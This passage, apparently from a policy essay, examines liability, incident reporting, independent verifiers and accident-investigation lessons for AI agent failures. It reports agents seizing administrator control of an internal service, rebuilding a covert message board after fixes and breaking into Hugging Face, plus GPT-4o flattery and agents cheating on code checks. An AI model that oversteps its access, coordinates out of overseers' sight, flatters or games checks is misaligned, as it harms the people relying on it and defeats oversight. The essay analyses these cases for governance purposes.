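4. If the vendor complies but the case is still excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the family demonstrates that what it can't prove is at least likely.

The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. To do so, it would want a complete and checkable record, which gives careful companies a reason to keep one.

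Careless companies may have a reason not to keep logs. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a vendor that deleted its logs after 30 days has none to disclose. The presumption against a defendant that refuses to disclose would therefore not clearly apply, and the family would have to rely on the fourth stage. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, where it applies, is too short to solve this. The family has three years to sue from when it knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and whom to sue, with an outer limit in most cases of ten years from when the product went on the market. Keeping every log for ten years would be excessive, but a company that learns of a possible claim should immediately stop deleting the relevant ones.

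### American reporting laws and the FRONTIER Act

State laws on the largest AI developers concentrate on catastrophes. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Neither law would cover an overpayment for gloves. California counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

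Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Congress may override such laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that a draft federal bill could displace three state laws on frontier developers.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a separate, bipartisan bill. It was referred to committee on 23 July and is pending there, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported that in August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, sought a September committee session and new language on containing AI systems.

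The bill would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. "Loss of control" of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, though the bill doesn't define the phrase. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. If that was a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, the day the events leading to the break-in began. A confidential report might not have stopped those events, but the government would have had a dated record of what the company knew.

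The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verifier with a federal licence. Compared with the agreements of autumn 2026, the verifier would be in a much stronger position:

- It could demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff.
- It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not soften it first.
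- It would have to describe any material limit on its access.
- The government could order an extra assessment after an incident.

Under the bill, the verifier and developer would keep the reports and supporting material for at least five years. A developer that obstructed the process could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. These penalties may not deter a company with billions in revenue, but the bill also allows injunctions.

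The bill gives the verifier broad protection. If a catastrophic risk it had assessed came about, victims could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". A careless verifier could lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing. Some protection is reasonable, since few organisations would accept the work if one missed warning could bankrupt them. But the developer would choose its verifier, and a verifier that wants to keep a client has a motive to be lenient. The threat of a lawsuit could have offset that motive, but the bill leaves that job to licensing officials.

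### "Going rogue" and the company's choices

The central point of *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) is that a better monitor or a fuller log would not have settled whether OpenAI should resume its tests. Singh objects to describing the Hugging Face incident as agents "going rogue" because the phrase presents the agents' autonomy as the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the break-in possible. OpenAI had trained the agents to persist and let them choose how to pursue the task, a freedom that Singh and Samir Passi call "delegated discretion". Singh holds that whoever builds or deploys an agent must maintain the limits on what it does, even when nobody anticipated the particular course it took.

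Singh also explains how a company can detect a problem without understanding it. A researcher finds odd behaviour in one transcript, a security system flags suspicious credentials, and an engineer notices a faulty service. At OpenAI, the people leading the 5 July response didn't know about the message board that colleagues had found in June. They fixed the vulnerability and tightened access, the tests resumed, and the agents built a new board. Singh compares this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which each decision to accept a technical problem made the next one easier to accept. Singh proposes a safety team with the power to refuse a restart, and a written record of the evidence and reasons behind each decision to continue.

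Experiments support the argument. In the AISI replays, an explicit order not to attack sharply reduced attacks. New instructions and a new scaffold did the same in OpenAI's test after the Hugging Face incident. Agents with similar freedom behaved very differently under conditions that people chose, so autonomy can't be the whole explanation.

Singh's view is harder to apply when the developer could not have foreseen the behaviour. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had each looked beneficial but were harmful together. Researchers already knew, however, that training on users' approval could encourage flattery. OpenAI may not have been able to predict how the changes would interact, but it could have tested for flattery. Similarly, under negligence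 law in England and the United States, a defendant can often be liable if the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the way it came about was not.

Responsibility is harder to assign in Vaid's experiments on cheating, where one ordinary sentence about which code the system would accept led to much of the early cheating. A company that put such a sentence in its instructions would have chosen to include it, but could not reasonably have predicted its effect, so blaming the company for the first cheat would be unfair. The company should still have to explain what happened, repair any damage and change the sentence. If the same thing happened again, it could no longer claim that the effect was unpredictable.

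So "responsible" has to cover several obligations. In Bovens's sense of accountability, a company owes an explanation even for a failure it could not have foreseen, whereas negligence usually requires that the failure was foreseeable. The European directive falls between the two. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence for some products. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. If it still controls the product after the sale, as a developer does when it runs a model on its own servers, knowledge that emerges while it has control also counts.

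Foreseeability also changes with time, so an investigator needs dated evidence of what staff knew. Agents organising themselves through an internal service may have surprised everyone at OpenAI in June, but it was no longer a surprise when the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI has since reported that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but that monitoring wasn't running on these tests. The reason can't be learned from transcripts, so an investigator needs internal messages and the record of who approved the restart.

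### How sure does a finding have to be?

The answer depends on what someone will do with it. These are some of the thresholds, from roughly the lowest to the highest:

| Decision | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Try a repair | The diagnosis might be right, and the repair is cheap and safe |
| Order disclosure under the European directive | The claim is plausible |
| Report an incident under the FRONTIER Act | Facts that support a "reasonable belief" |
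| Report a serious incident under the AI Act | A "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link |
| Win an ordinary civil claim in England or the United States | More likely than not |
| Win a claim against a verifier under the FRONTIER Act | "Clear and convincing evidence" |

A tool that identifies the right step a quarter of the time is useful for debugging, because a wrong lead wastes only some reading time. A regulator needs stronger evidence to open an inquiry, but it can act on a pattern across runs without explaining any single run. If 1% to 2% of the purchasing agent's runs contain a wrong payment, a regulator could reasonably question the vendor before anyone knows what caused each error.

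A court has to decide about one run. Based on the invented replays, a correct note would more likely than not have prevented this overpayment, with an estimated probability of at least two thirds. But with only 20 replays of each kind, the 95% interval for the two-thirds figure is about 34% to 83%, using the usual approximation for a ratio of two rates. With about 60 replays of each kind and the same failure rates, the whole interval would be above 50%. A civil court doesn't require that degree of statistical certainty, but it should know how uncertain the estimate is.

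US federal courts consider a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. The rate has to match the question before the court. An expert could truthfully say that the company's scanner clears 98% of sound runs, even though only about a third of the runs it flags are real failures. A judge who heard only the 98% figure would probably draw the wrong conclusion about a flagged run.

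An expert who names a step as the cause should therefore disclose:

- how often the method finds the right step in runs of similar length, and how often people agree on it
- which definition of the cause the expert used, and whether the choice came before or after reading the log
- every method and model tried, including those that pointed elsewhere
- the number of replays, any that the expert excluded, and whether the model was the exact version involved
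- who supplied the record, and what the expert did to check that it was complete

Agreement between two language models deserves little extra weight unless the expert can show that the models make different mistakes. If two people labelled the run and chose different steps, the court should hear both explanations.

### What air accident inquiries can teach

Aviation separates investigating accidents from assigning blame. Under the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about probable cause out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can use much of the factual evidence. The idea is that pilots, mechanics and managers will be more candid if investigators aren't collecting material to use against them.

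Ezell and colleagues describe the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use to sort causes into four levels. The method transfers well to agents. In the purchasing run, the unsafe act is the note at step 31, and its precondition is a price list that shows prices per box next to orders counted in pairs. The failure of supervision is the missing payment limit, and the organisational influence might be pressure to process invoices with fewer staff. Investigators who work through all four levels are less likely to stop at the model's mistake.

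The promise of protection is less useful with the agent itself. It has no career or licence to lose, so there is no reason to expect immunity to produce a fuller account. The staff who set the payment limits or approved a restart might be more candid if promised protection, and they often know things the transcripts don't record.

Air accident investigators also have the legal power to take custody of the wreckage and the flight recorders, whose contents follow a common standard. Investigators of AI agents mostly work with whatever the company chose to record and agrees to share, and the developer can withdraw the model before anyone tests it. Agent failures can also be less obvious than a crash. For example, an overpayment can go unnoticed in a ledger for months.

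The biggest difference is that after a plane crash, courts and regulators can assign liability separately, so the safety investigators can leave it to them. After the Hugging Face incident, the only outside inquiry into the agents' conduct was one OpenAI had invited, and it could not assess the company's safeguards. Air accident investigators routinely examine a company's decisions about safeguards, because they can't prevent the next accident otherwise. It is reasonable for an inquiry to promise not to assign blame when another body can do so with its own evidence. Without such a body, the promise protects the company, and nobody with the power to impose consequences examines its decisions.
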